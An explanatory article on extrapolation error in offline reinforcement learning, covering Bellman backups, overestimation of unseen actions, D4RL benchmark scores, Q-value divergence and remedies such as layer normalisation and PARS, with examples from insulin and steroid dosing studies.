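# Extrapolation error on unseen actions in offline reinforcement learning

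## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that produces rules for making a sequence of decisions, where each decision changes the situation for the next. Usually, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its rule to collect more total reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program takes no actions while it learns. It must find the best rule it can using only a fixed dataset of decisions that people or other programs made earlier. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) avoids that name because "batch" has other uses in the field.

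Offline reinforcement learning usually aims to learn a better policy than the one that produced the data. A better policy must choose different actions in some situations, and the dataset may contain little or no evidence about what would have followed from them. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions, and most of the difficulty comes from having to answer them without new experiments.

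### A dosing problem

Many patients have high blood glucose after heart surgery, and clinicians adjust their insulin hour by hour. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) used the hospital records of 5,228 patients to learn a dosing rule for the first day after the operation.

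The *state* is the information available when a decision is made. Here it consists of more than 70 features for each hour, including recent glucose readings, doses of blood-pressure drugs and whether the patient is on a ventilator. The standard theory assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption is the "Markov" in *Markov decision process*, the formal name for such a problem. A hospital chart satisfies it only approximately. This one omits food, for example, though patients eat little on the first day.

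The *action* is the number of units of insulin given in that hour. The *reward* is a score that Desman and colleagues set at +0.2 when glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL, decreased linearly outside that range, and fixed at −1 below 70 mg/dL and at 220 mg/dL or above. They also subtracted 0.001 times the square of the dose to discourage large doses.

Someone has to choose that formula, and different choices define different learning problems. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, studied steroid doses chosen once a day in steps of 50 mg. Their main reward was +1 if the patient survived and −1 if not, so almost all the reward information comes at the end.

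The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps ahead by γ². With the insulin rule's γ of 0.67, a reward six hours away keeps about 9% of its weight, and the rule's effective horizon is about three hours. The steroid study used a γ of 0.99, which makes sense when survival is nearly all that matters, and a reward six days away keeps 94% of its weight.

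A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The policy that produced the dataset is the *behaviour policy*. In hospital records it is a mixture of many clinicians' habits, and nobody has it written down. The *Q-function* puts a number on a single decision:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

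$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy π from then on. With an accurate Q-function, it is easy to improve a policy by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

### The Bellman backup

The records do not give the Q-function of a new policy directly. They show what happened when clinicians chose the later doses, and the new policy would have chosen some of them differently. The way round this is to break the long sum into one observed step and an estimate of the rest. The dataset therefore takes the form of transitions, each holding a state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. For each transition the algorithm computes a target,

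$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

and moves its current estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards it. This update is the *Bellman backup*.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 200, a clinician gives 4 units, and an hour later the reading is 170. If the reward is based on the new reading, it is 0.2 minus a penalty of 0.016 for the dose, or 0.184. If the policy would give 2 units at 170, and the current Q-function assigns that dose a value of 0.4, then the target for giving 4 units at 200 is 0.184 + 0.67 × 0.4, or about 0.45.

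The two readings, the 4 units and the reward come from the data, but the 0.4 is the current Q-function's estimate for 2 units, the dose chosen by the policy under training. Possibly no clinician ever gave 2 units to a patient in that condition. Using one learned estimate as part of the target for another is called *bootstrapping*. If the algorithm keeps a separate table entry for every state and action and knows the true probability of every transition, repeated backups converge on the correct Q-function. Convergence is not guaranteed for a neural network that has to generalise from a limited sample.

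*Q-learning*, the best-known algorithm of this kind, does without a separate policy and simply assumes the *greedy* choice, the action with the highest estimated value:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum runs over every permitted action, including those the data barely cover. In the insulin records, the average dose was 2.2 units an hour, and doses above 10 units made up 2.29% of the total. Desman and colleagues capped the dose at 10 because higher doses were so rare, and for safety. Even below the cap, a dose of 9 units for a patient with near-normal glucose must be very rare. The network still produces a value for it, and the maximum uses that value if it is the largest, whether or not it is accurate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

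Comparing eleven whole-number doses is trivial. Comparing every possible combination of forces on a robot's joints is not, and for such continuous actions most methods use an *actor-critic* arrangement with two networks. The critic is the Q-function. The actor is the policy, a network that takes in a state and puts out an action. Training alternates between them:

1. The algorithm draws transitions from the dataset and moves the critic towards the Bellman target, with the actor supplying the action at the next state.
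2. It draws states from the dataset, lets the actor propose an action in each, and adjusts the actor's parameters in whatever direction raises the critic's score.

The second step does not use the logged actions. In its basic form, it treats a high-scoring action the same way whether the dataset contains a thousand records of it or none.

### Learning with and without correction

In online learning, new data correct the critic's overestimates. Suppose the critic overrates 9 units of insulin for a simulated patient. The policy gives 9 units, the simulated glucose collapses, a reward of −1 enters the data, and the next backups lower the estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overrating unfamiliar actions can even be useful online, because it leads the policy to collect data where they are lacking.

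During offline training, the policy never actually gives the 9 units, so no new transition can correct the estimate. Further backups then carry the estimate into the values of the states that lead there.

Q-learning and many actor-critic methods are *off-policy*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines an off-policy method as one that learns about one policy from data that a different policy generated. The simplest offline method loads the logged records into an ordinary Q-learning program and turns data collection off. In normal use, these programs keep collecting data as they learn, and the new data correct errors in their value estimates. The loss of this correction is easy to overlook because the definition of off-policy suggests that these methods can learn from any log.

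The reasons for learning from a fixed dataset are mostly practical. Trial and error can be dangerous. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* describes how a program learning this way might prescribe far too much insulin in pursuit of short-term reward and put a patient in hospital. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* cites safety and ethics as the reason medical studies often rely on historical data. Cost is another reason, because a dialogue system that learns online needs to talk to many live people. Often the logs also already exist, and *Offline Learning for Planning* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2020) mentions publicly downloadable records from unmanned vehicles, medicine and human-robot interaction.

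Having only logged data also makes it hard to judge a new policy. Both dosing studies relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which runs Bellman backups for the finished policy and so depends on the same kind of estimate as training. On this measure, the insulin rule scored 0.0 against the clinicians' −1.29 on held-out patients from the same hospital, and −0.63 against −1.02 on patients from other hospitals. The second comparison is fairer because Desman and colleagues had chosen their model from 200 by its score on the first group. Senior intensivists who reviewed 20 cases without knowing the source of the doses also rated the rule's doses at least as highly as those of experienced clinicians, but no patient received them.

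The steroid figures look less reliable. In the main cohort, 1,185 of 3,070 patients died, which puts the clinicians' average survival reward at about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding daily rewards for improvement, worth at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days. Even with the maximum for every patient, the average total would be only about 1.3, but their estimate for the clinicians' policy is 1.84. Unless the reward was on a different scale, the estimate is higher than the clinicians could have earned, and the learned policy's lead of 0.10 over it is hard to trust.

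### Imitation as the baseline

Another option is *behavioural cloning*, which copies the clinicians by training a network with supervised learning to predict the logged action from the state. It needs no rewards or Q-function, so it doesn't require estimating the value of actions nobody took. Other offline methods are of little use if they can't outperform this baseline.

Cloning has its own troubles. Small mistakes compound, because a wrong action can lead to a state unlike any in the data, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Levine and colleagues give the standard result: with an error rate of ε on familiar states, the number of mistakes over $H$ steps can grow as $H^2\varepsilon$. For 24 hourly decisions and a 1% error rate that is almost 6 mistakes. If an expert could label the states that the copy itself reaches, the figure would be $H\varepsilon$, or about a quarter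 of a mistake. (Offline reinforcement learning is not immune to this drift either.)

More fundamentally, a cloned policy reproduces the demonstrators' mistakes. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong et al., 2022) derives a bound on how far a cloned policy falls short of the best possible one. Part of the bound shrinks as the dataset grows, but the rest reflects the gap between the demonstrators and the best policy, which more data cannot remove. The paper's bound for a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided the data cover what the best policy would do.

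Cloning is still a serious baseline. Kumar and colleagues showed that, given data from a flawless expert and no special structure in the task, no offline method can improve much on cloning's worst case. Reinforcement learning has the advantage when the data are noisy and the task is long. It can also have the advantage with expert data if rewards are sparse or only a few states require exactly the right action.

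Reinforcement learning can also combine parts of different records, which researchers call *stitching*. If one record runs from A to B and another from B to C, Bellman backups carry the value of reaching C back through B to A, so the learned policy can go from A to C even though no single record does. Plain cloning does not use rewards to choose which way to go from B.

### The D4RL benchmark

To compare methods, researchers need to run each learned policy and measure its reward, which hospitals do not allow. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) uses simulators as a compromise. The algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, and the researcher then runs its policy in the simulator that the data came from. The most quoted tasks are Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, each of which requires a simulated body to move forward. Each task has several datasets, collected with different behaviour policies.

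| Dataset | Source of the data | Steps for Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial parameters | 1,000,000 |
| medium | a policy whose online training stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay, or "mixed" | everything recorded while the medium policy was in training | 200,920 |
| medium-expert | expert and weaker data in equal parts | 2,000,000 |

There are also pure expert datasets, but Fu and colleagues leave them out of their main results for these three bodies. AntMaze calls for stitching, because a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand, includes datasets with just 25 human demonstrations.

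Raw rewards differ wildly in scale between tasks, so papers report a *normalised score*:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

Scores are normalized so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. On Hopper, the expert's return is 3,234.3 and a random policy's is about −20. A policy cloned from the medium dataset had a return of 923.5, for a normalized score of 29.0. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. Cloning on Hopper's medium-expert data scored 111.9, higher than every offline reinforcement learning method in the original comparison.

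The definition of the expert score varies by task. For the three moving bodies, it is the score of a policy trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and for AntMaze it is an estimate of the highest possible score. Tuning is also a weak point, because researchers had been adjusting their algorithms' settings by running trial policies in the simulator, which nobody could do with patients. Fu and colleagues therefore set aside separate tasks for tuning.

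Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark but depends on unmaintained simulator software. They regenerated its maze and manipulation tasks on current software and added new locomotion datasets with stronger experts. The new HalfCheetah expert's return is 1.34 times that of D4RL's expert, and the new Walker2d expert's is 1.49 times, so a score of 100 now represents better performance. The data also changed, and cloning on the new "medium" Hopper dataset scores 94.5, compared with 29.0 on the D4RL dataset of the same name. A normalised score therefore means little without the dataset's name and version.

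## How values of unseen actions become overestimated

Extrapolation error is error in a value estimate that comes from relying on state-action pairs the data does not cover. A network may rate an untried dose of insulin too low as easily as too high. But the policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it tends to choose those rated too high, and the Bellman backup then carries these overestimates into the values of earlier states.

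### Estimates with no record to correct them

In each training step, the algorithm takes a record from the dataset and adjusts the Q-function to shrink the squared difference

$$\big(Q(s,a) - [\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,]\big)^2.$$

The values of $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ come from the record, while $a'$ comes from the policy. The algorithm treats everything in the square brackets as a fixed number, so this step moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target but does not correct $Q(s',a')$. That correction requires another record in which somebody took $a'$ in $s'$. If the dataset has no such record, no part of the loss compares $Q(s',a')$ with an observed outcome. A low loss on held-out records does not show that $Q(s',a')$ is accurate, because those records contain the same clinicians' choices.

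When a table has a separate entry for each state-action pair, the entry for an unseen pair keeps its initial value. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning on a fixed dataset then converges to the correct values for a different problem, in which every unseen action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial table value. For example, the clinicians' insulin policy had an estimated value of −1.29, so a table initialized to zeros would rank every untried dose above their average care.

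A neural network has no separate entry for each state-action pair, so its estimate for an unseen pair shifts whenever training on other pairs changes the shared parameters. This is often useful, since a network with plenty of records for 3 and 5 units can probably make a reasonable estimate for 4. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called DMG that deliberately allows such mild extrapolation. However, nothing in the loss distinguishes reasonable estimates for unseen pairs from wildly wrong ones.

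Fujimoto and colleagues give a small example in which the program moves between states $s_0$ and $s_1$ and can choose $a_0$ or $a_1$ in each. Taking $a_1$ in $s_0$ gives a reward of 1, and every other choice gives 0. The dataset has two records, both from the best policy. In one, the program takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ and moves to $s_1$. In the other, it takes $a_0$ in $s_1$ and moves back to $s_0$. The learning method is kernel-based, so it estimates an action's value from records of the same action in similar states. Each action has only one record, so the method gives it the same value in both states.

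At γ = 0.9, the method correctly values the two recorded pairs at 5.26 and 4.74. But it also assigns a value of 5.26 to $a_1$ in $s_1$, a pair that does not appear in the data. The true value of that pair is at most 4.74, because $a_1$ gives no reward in $s_1$ and can at best lead back to $s_0$. The greedy policy therefore chooses $a_1$ in both states and fails to reproduce the policy that generated the data.

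### Maximisation selects the largest error

Suppose a state has one well-measured action worth exactly 1 and ten unseen actions each worth 0. The estimates for the unseen actions are right on average, but each has an independent standard normal error. The largest of the ten errors averages about 1.54, and in about 82% of cases at least one unseen action is estimated to be worth more than the measured one. On average, a greedy policy would therefore earn about 0.18 instead of 1, and the backup would assign the state a value of about 1.6.

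The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the expected excess at about 0.85 standard deviations for three options and around 2 for 30. For 1,000, it is about 3.2. The term "optimizer's curse" comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis, where people also rank alternatives by imperfect estimates. The usual remedy is to model each estimate's uncertainty and adjust for it, but a plain Q-network gives each action a single value with no measure of uncertainty.

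It may seem odd that errors averaging zero can produce a bias. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, explained this for Q-learning long before deep networks were common. If the algorithm averaged the estimates, high and low errors would cancel. The maximum has no such balance, because an action with a low error drops out of contention while an action with a high error can set the result. For $n$ actions of equal true value, with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, a single backup overestimates the target by an average of

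$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With ten actions and γ = 0.99, the average overestimate is 0.81ε. It is largest when all actions have equal true values. If the best action leads the others by more than 2ε, errors cannot change which action ranks first, and the average overestimate is zero. For unseen actions, however, ε is unknown. In one of Thrun and Schwartz's robot simulations, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

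The errors do not have to be independent, or even random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered $m$ actions that all have the same true value $V$, with errors that sum to zero and have a mean square of $C$. They proved that

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

If the errors sum to zero but are not all zero, at least one must be positive, and taking the maximum selects the largest. For ten actions with $C$ = 1, the smallest possible overestimate is 1/3, which occurs when nine actions are each 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low. Normally distributed errors produce a much larger overestimate, 1.54 on average.

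Van Hasselt and colleagues also showed the effect without any noise. They fitted a separate polynomial for each of ten actions to exact values at sampled states, leaving out two neighbouring states for each action. All ten actions had the same true value, yet the highest of the ten curves lay above it almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but overestimated more because it was further off in the gaps. A function can therefore fit its data well and still be wrong elsewhere.

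In online learning, more experience reduces overestimation. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on Q-learning's overestimation in a simple problem with $k$ actions, reward noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ episodes. The bound is of order $\sigma\sqrt{k\log k}/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many episodes halve it. Offline, more records from the same clinicians would improve the estimates for doses they give, but a dose they never give would still have no records.

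In actor-critic methods, training the actor has much the same effect as taking a maximum. *SMAC* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which overestimated values of unseen actions raise the training targets, and the higher values then lead the policy to choose those actions more often.

*Double Q-learning* addresses the selection problem by using one value function to choose the action and another to evaluate it. In the ten-action example, an independent second estimate of a chosen unseen action would average 0, which removes the inflated value from the target. But the policy would still choose an action worth 0 over one worth 1. If both value functions learn from the same records, their errors on unseen actions also may not be independent.

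### Bootstrapping accumulates the error

In the two-state example, the kernel method valued the recorded pairs correctly because its backups used only recorded actions. If the maximum ran over both actions, as in ordinary Q-learning, the target for $a_1$ in $s_0$ would use the value of $a_1$ in $s_1$, which the method copies from its estimate for $a_1$ in $s_0$. Each update would set that estimate to 1 plus 0.9 times itself, so it would settle at 10, while the correct value is 5.26. The value would nearly double, even though the record of $a_1$ in $s_0$ is accurate, because the target uses an action that was never tried in $s_1$.

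More generally, suppose that choosing the action at each next state adds an excess $e$ on top of any error already there. If the values are currently too high by $E$, the next backup makes them too high by γ($E$ + $e$). Starting from no error and repeating this gives

$$\gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \gamma^3 e + \dots = \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The discount factor makes an enormous difference. The two columns below use the values of γ from the insulin and steroid studies.

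| Number of backups | Excess at γ = 0.67 | Excess at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67$e$ | 0.99$e$ |
| 10 | 1.99$e$ | 9.5$e$ |
| 100 | 2.03$e$ | 62.8$e$ |
| no limit | 2.03$e$ | 99$e$ |

With an excess of $e$ = 1.54 at every step, the values at γ = 0.99 would be about 152 too high. The error is usually smaller in real problems, because many states have good data and episodes end. A chain of seven backups, roughly the length of a week of daily steroid decisions, accumulates an error of only 6.7$e$.

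*Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) uses a simpler model without discounting, in which each backup adds an error of at most ε, so $D$ chained backups give a total error of at most $D$ε. On this account, a method that needs fewer backups to carry a reward back to the start should have smaller errors. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed bound of ε per backup, which is hardest to justify for unseen actions.

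Overestimation is harmful when it is uneven across states and actions. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every value leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Bootstrapping spreads uneven errors to preceding states. Offline data make such errors likely because they include many observed outcomes for some state-action pairs and few or none for others.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the accumulation into an inequality. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the estimate after $k$ rounds of Q-learning and the value under the best policy. Let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the *Bellman error*, the distance between the new estimate and an exact backup of the previous one. Then

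$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\Big].$$

(The paper writes the maximum outside the expectation, which comes to the same thing when each action has only one possible next state.)

The total error is at most the new error from this round plus the discounted error from the next state. Training directly reduces $\delta_k$ only at recorded pairs, so Kumar and colleagues expect it to be high at unseen ones. Because the maximum covers every action, one badly estimated action in the next state is enough to loosen the bound, even for a pair with plenty of data. If the Bellman error stayed at a constant δ everywhere, the bound would approach δ/(1−γ), which equals the earlier total when δ = γ$e$. The inequality limits only the size of the error; its upward direction comes from maximisation.

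### Three causes and a formula

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes. The simplest is *absent data*. If the dataset has no records near a state-action pair, the estimate of that pair's value can be arbitrarily bad.

*Model bias* can affect actions that do appear in the data. When an action has several possible outcomes, a finite dataset gives inaccurate estimates of their probabilities. Suppose a dose causes dangerously low glucose in 10% of patients in a certain condition, and the dataset has five records of that dose in that condition. There is a 59% chance that none of the five shows the bad outcome, in which case the backups compute the dose's value as if the dose were safe.

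*Training mismatch* occurs when the loss weights actions differently from how often the new policy would choose them. The usual loss counts every record equally, so common actions dominate it. If high doses make up 2% of the records, the network can fit them badly with little effect on the loss, even when the new policy would give high doses half the time.

A natural response to training mismatch is to reweight the records, multiplying the loss for each one by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking that action to the behaviour policy's. An action that clinicians chose 0.1% of the time and the new policy chooses 50% of the time gets a weight of 500. This gives the rare records more influence on training, though the estimate may then rest on one or two patients. If there are no records of the action, reweighting can't help because there is no loss to multiply. Kim and Lee (2026)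 likewise argue in *Frictional Q-Learning* that when the loss is changed to match the current policy, no set of weights can reconstruct a missing state-action pair.

For problems small enough for a table, Fujimoto and colleagues give an exact formula for the error of a fixed policy π. Let $p_M(s'|s,a)$ be the true probability of moving to $s'$, and $p_B(s'|s,a)$ the proportion of the dataset's records of $(s,a)$ that lead there. $Q^\pi$ is the policy's true value, and $Q^\pi_B$ is its value computed from the dataset. The error is $\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_B(s,a)$, so a negative number means an overestimate. It satisfies

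$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon(s,a) ={}& \sum_{s'} \big[p_M(s'|s,a) - p_B(s'|s,a)\big]\Big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q^\pi_B(s',a')\Big] \\
&+ \gamma\sum_{s'} p_M(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a').
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the error that arises at this pair. Its first bracket is the gap between the true probability of an outcome and its frequency in the data. The second bracket is the estimated value of that outcome, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Wrong probabilities cause no error if all the outcomes have the same value, since the gaps sum to zero, but they cause a large error if the missing outcome is disastrous. For an unseen pair, the formula uses the imaginary ending whose reward is the initial table value, so the whole error is the true value minus that initial value.

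The term on the bottom line is the error carried back from later decisions. It is the discounted average of the errors at the next state, weighted by the true transition probabilities and the new policy's action probabilities. These weights do not depend on how often the clinicians took each next action, so an action they never took can account for the whole average.

Suppose every action has one certain outcome and the dataset contains a record of $a$ in $s$. The top line is then zero. If the policy's next action is unseen, with a table value of 5 and a true value of 1, its error is −4. At γ = 0.99, this gives the recorded pair an error of −3.96. In this setting, one accurate record removes the error that arises at the pair itself, but not the error from later actions. The error disappears only if the policy takes recorded actions at every later step, which is the idea behind batch-constrained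 methods.

This formula compares two values of the same policy, so it does not show how far that policy falls short of the best one. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) derives a version that measures the error against the best policy's value. This version also has to account for the different actions the two policies would choose at the next state. Overestimating an unseen action can then cause harm in two ways, by inflating the value estimate and by leading the learned policy away from a better action.

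### Unseen actions in training and unseen states in use

A policy learned offline can also meet states that the data does not cover, but this happens at a different time. During training, both $s$ and $s'$ come from the dataset, and only $a'$ may be new. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore note that the backups evaluate the Q-function at unseen actions but never at unseen states. (The edge of the data is a partial exception. If hospital records stop after 24 hours, the final state appears with no action after it, and every action there is unseen unless the algorithm treats the state as the end of the episode.)

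Once the policy is in use, its actions help determine which states come next. An insulin policy that gives larger doses than the clinicians did may produce combinations of falling glucose and recent high doses that no patient in the records had. The policy still chooses a dose for such a patient, based on what it learned from other states. That dose could be poor even if every training target had been accurate, and mistakes can then compound as they do for a cloned policy.

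Unseen actions can distort the value estimates during training, before the policy has treated any patients, and training for longer can increase the errors. Unseen states cause problems later, when the policy is in use. Keeping the policy close to recorded actions directly addresses the training problem and also tends to keep patients in familiar states, but it cannot guarantee that they stay there when outcomes are partly random or small differences add up. Some methods therefore handle states separately. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes one called SCAS, which uses a learned model of how states change to steer the policy back from unfamiliar states and also discourages unseen actions.

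## What happens when neural networks are trained this way

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether extrapolation error is large enough to matter in practice. They trained agents on Hopper with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method that does nothing to keep the actor near logged actions. In each of three tests, one DDPG agent produced the data and a second learned only from that data. The second agent did much worse than the first every time, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.

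In the first test, the collecting agent trained for a million steps with strong random noise added to its actions, so that the data would cover a wide range of states and actions. A second agent then trained offline on all of the data, and its value estimates were highly unstable despite this variety. In another test, the data were a million transitions from an expert agent that had already finished training. The offline agent soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn.

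In the remaining test, which is the most informative, both agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm, from one shared buffer that held everything the first agent experienced. The second agent still fell far behind in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. The first agent learned well from the same data, so bad data can't be the reason. The difference is that the buffer held the results of actions the first agent had overrated, but not necessarily of those the second overrated.

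*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeated the shared-data test on 57 Atari games and found the same general failure. After 100 million training steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average, but strong and growing overestimation appeared in only about 12 of the games. A policy can fail without exploding value estimates because it chooses the wrong action whenever that action has the highest estimate.

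In their 2019 paper on bootstrapping error, Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on expert data from HalfCheetah. The policy's returns stayed negative while its Q-values grew so large that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale. Larger datasets did not fix the problem, so it was probably not overfitting, which more data usually reduces. More records from the same expert mostly repeat the same actions. Data from a random policy, which tries every action equally often, did much less harm for that reason. So expert data can be among the worst for training an unconstrained critic, even though they suit cloning best.

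### Straight lines beyond the data

Most critics in this research use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network, as a function of its input, is made of flat pieces that join where units switch on or off. Far enough out in any direction, no more units switch, and the output continues as a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that, outside the training range, a two-layer ReLU network's predictions quickly approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. In its experiments, this happened almost immediately.

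The theorem does not cover smoother units such as the GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides, even though the GELU itself rises on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

Suppose the insulin records for one type of patient stop at 4 units, where the estimated value is still rising by 0.05 per unit. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 10 units a value 0.3 higher than 4 units, even if the true value drops sharply at 6 units. A falling line would do little harm, because the policy would avoid high doses. But when a policy controls a robot with many joints, an upward trend in one direction can be enough to make it choose actions outside the data.

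*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) looked for this pattern in D4RL. It trained critics on recorded actions only, so no unseen action entered the targets, and then searched for the action each critic rated highest. On Hopper's medium dataset, recorded actions averaged 62% of the maximum possible size, while the top-rated actions averaged 95%. On three other datasets, the recorded actions averaged 81–84% and the top-rated ones 98–99%. These results are consistent with linear extrapolation, since a straight line reaches its highest point at the edge of the permitted range, though large actions are not necessarily bad.

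The same problem occurs with more elaborate policies, such as those that turn random noise into an action step by step. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of steering those steps with the critic's gradient. The method that produced the actions furthest from the dataset exploited errors in the Q-function and did not perform well.

### Updates that raise their own targets

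If each backup adds a fixed excess $e$, the accumulated error is bounded, with a limit of 99$e$ at γ = 0.99. With a neural network, the error can exceed this limit because the excess itself can grow. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, traced this growth to the way an update for one state-action pair changes the values of others.

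Take a recorded pair $x$ whose target depends on $x^*$, the next state together with the action the policy would choose there. Let $u$ be the target minus the current estimate. Training raises the estimate at $x$ by adjusting shared parameters, which also moves the estimate at $x^*$. The *neural tangent kernel*, $k(x^*,x)$, measures how strongly the two move together (it is the inner product of the network's gradients at the two inputs). After a small step with learning rate η, the gap becomes

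$$u_{\text{new}} = u\,\big[1 + \eta\,\big(\gamma\,k(x^*,x) - k(x,x)\big)\big].$$

If $\gamma\,k(x^*,x)$ is larger than $k(x,x)$, the target rises faster than the estimate being trained to match it. The gap between them widens, so the next update is larger, and the values diverge. Yue and colleagues call this *self-excitation*.

In a plain ReLU network, changing the prediction at one input can strongly affect the prediction at a distant input. In a two-layer example, changing the prediction at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. If the policy's next action were such a distant point, raising the estimate by 0.1 would raise the target by 0.45, and a gap of 1 between them would grow to 1.35.

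For a whole dataset, the same comparison forms a matrix, and the theory predicts divergence when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is positive. In the D4RL runs that Yue and colleagues plot, a positive value coincided with divergence. From steps 450 to 500 of one run, they predicted that the network would break down at step 605, and it did.

The theory assumes that the policy's preferred actions converge. They did in the experiments, always at the edge of the action range, but Yue and colleagues could not fully explain why. Their analysis also leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic that many implementations use to compute targets.

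### Layer normalisation and PARS

Yue and colleagues' remedy is *layer normalisation*, which recentres and rescales the outputs of each hidden layer so that their overall size stays roughly constant. *WOMBET* (2026) writes the resulting limit as

$$|Q(s,a)| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\psi(s,a)\rVert,$$

where $w$ holds the final layer's weights and ψ the normalised features. Since ψ has a limited size, a more extreme action cannot push the value up indefinitely. The limit itself can still rise if training enlarges the weights.

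Layer normalisation had a large effect where values had been diverging. On one of the large AntMaze datasets, diffusion Q-learning scored 1.6 at the end of training without layer normalisation and 65.4 with it. Yue and colleagues also cut nine locomotion datasets to a random 1% of their transitions. On these reduced datasets, layer normalisation raised conservative Q-learning's total score from about 50 to 300. It made little difference on the full datasets.

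A bounded estimate can still be too high. When *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* repeated its Hopper measurement with layer normalisation, the actions the critic rated highest averaged 94% of the maximum size, compared with 95% without it. The paper's method, PARS, is therefore designed to lower value estimates for actions outside the data. It combines layer normalisation with reward scaling and a penalty on infeasible actions.

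The simpler addition multiplies every reward by a large constant. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but the network must represent bigger differences in value with features of the same limited size, so it has to distinguish actions more finely. In a small regression problem, multiplying the outputs by 100 made the network treat points outside the data as much less similar to a point at the data's edge. Training that raises the values of recorded actions then has less effect on actions further from the data.

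PARS also penalises actions that are physically impossible. If a joint accepts forces between −1 and 1, PARS samples forces at least 100 times too large and trains the critic to give them the lowest possible value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a_{\text{far}})-Q_{\min})^2\big], \qquad Q_{\min} = \frac{c\,r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $y$ is the usual target, $c$ the reward multiplier, $r_{\min}$ the lowest reward and α the weight of the penalty. Assigning low values to actions far outside the permitted range tends to make the learned values slope downward beyond the data. Performance was worse when the penalised actions were close to the permitted range, probably because the penalty then distorted the values of actions within it.

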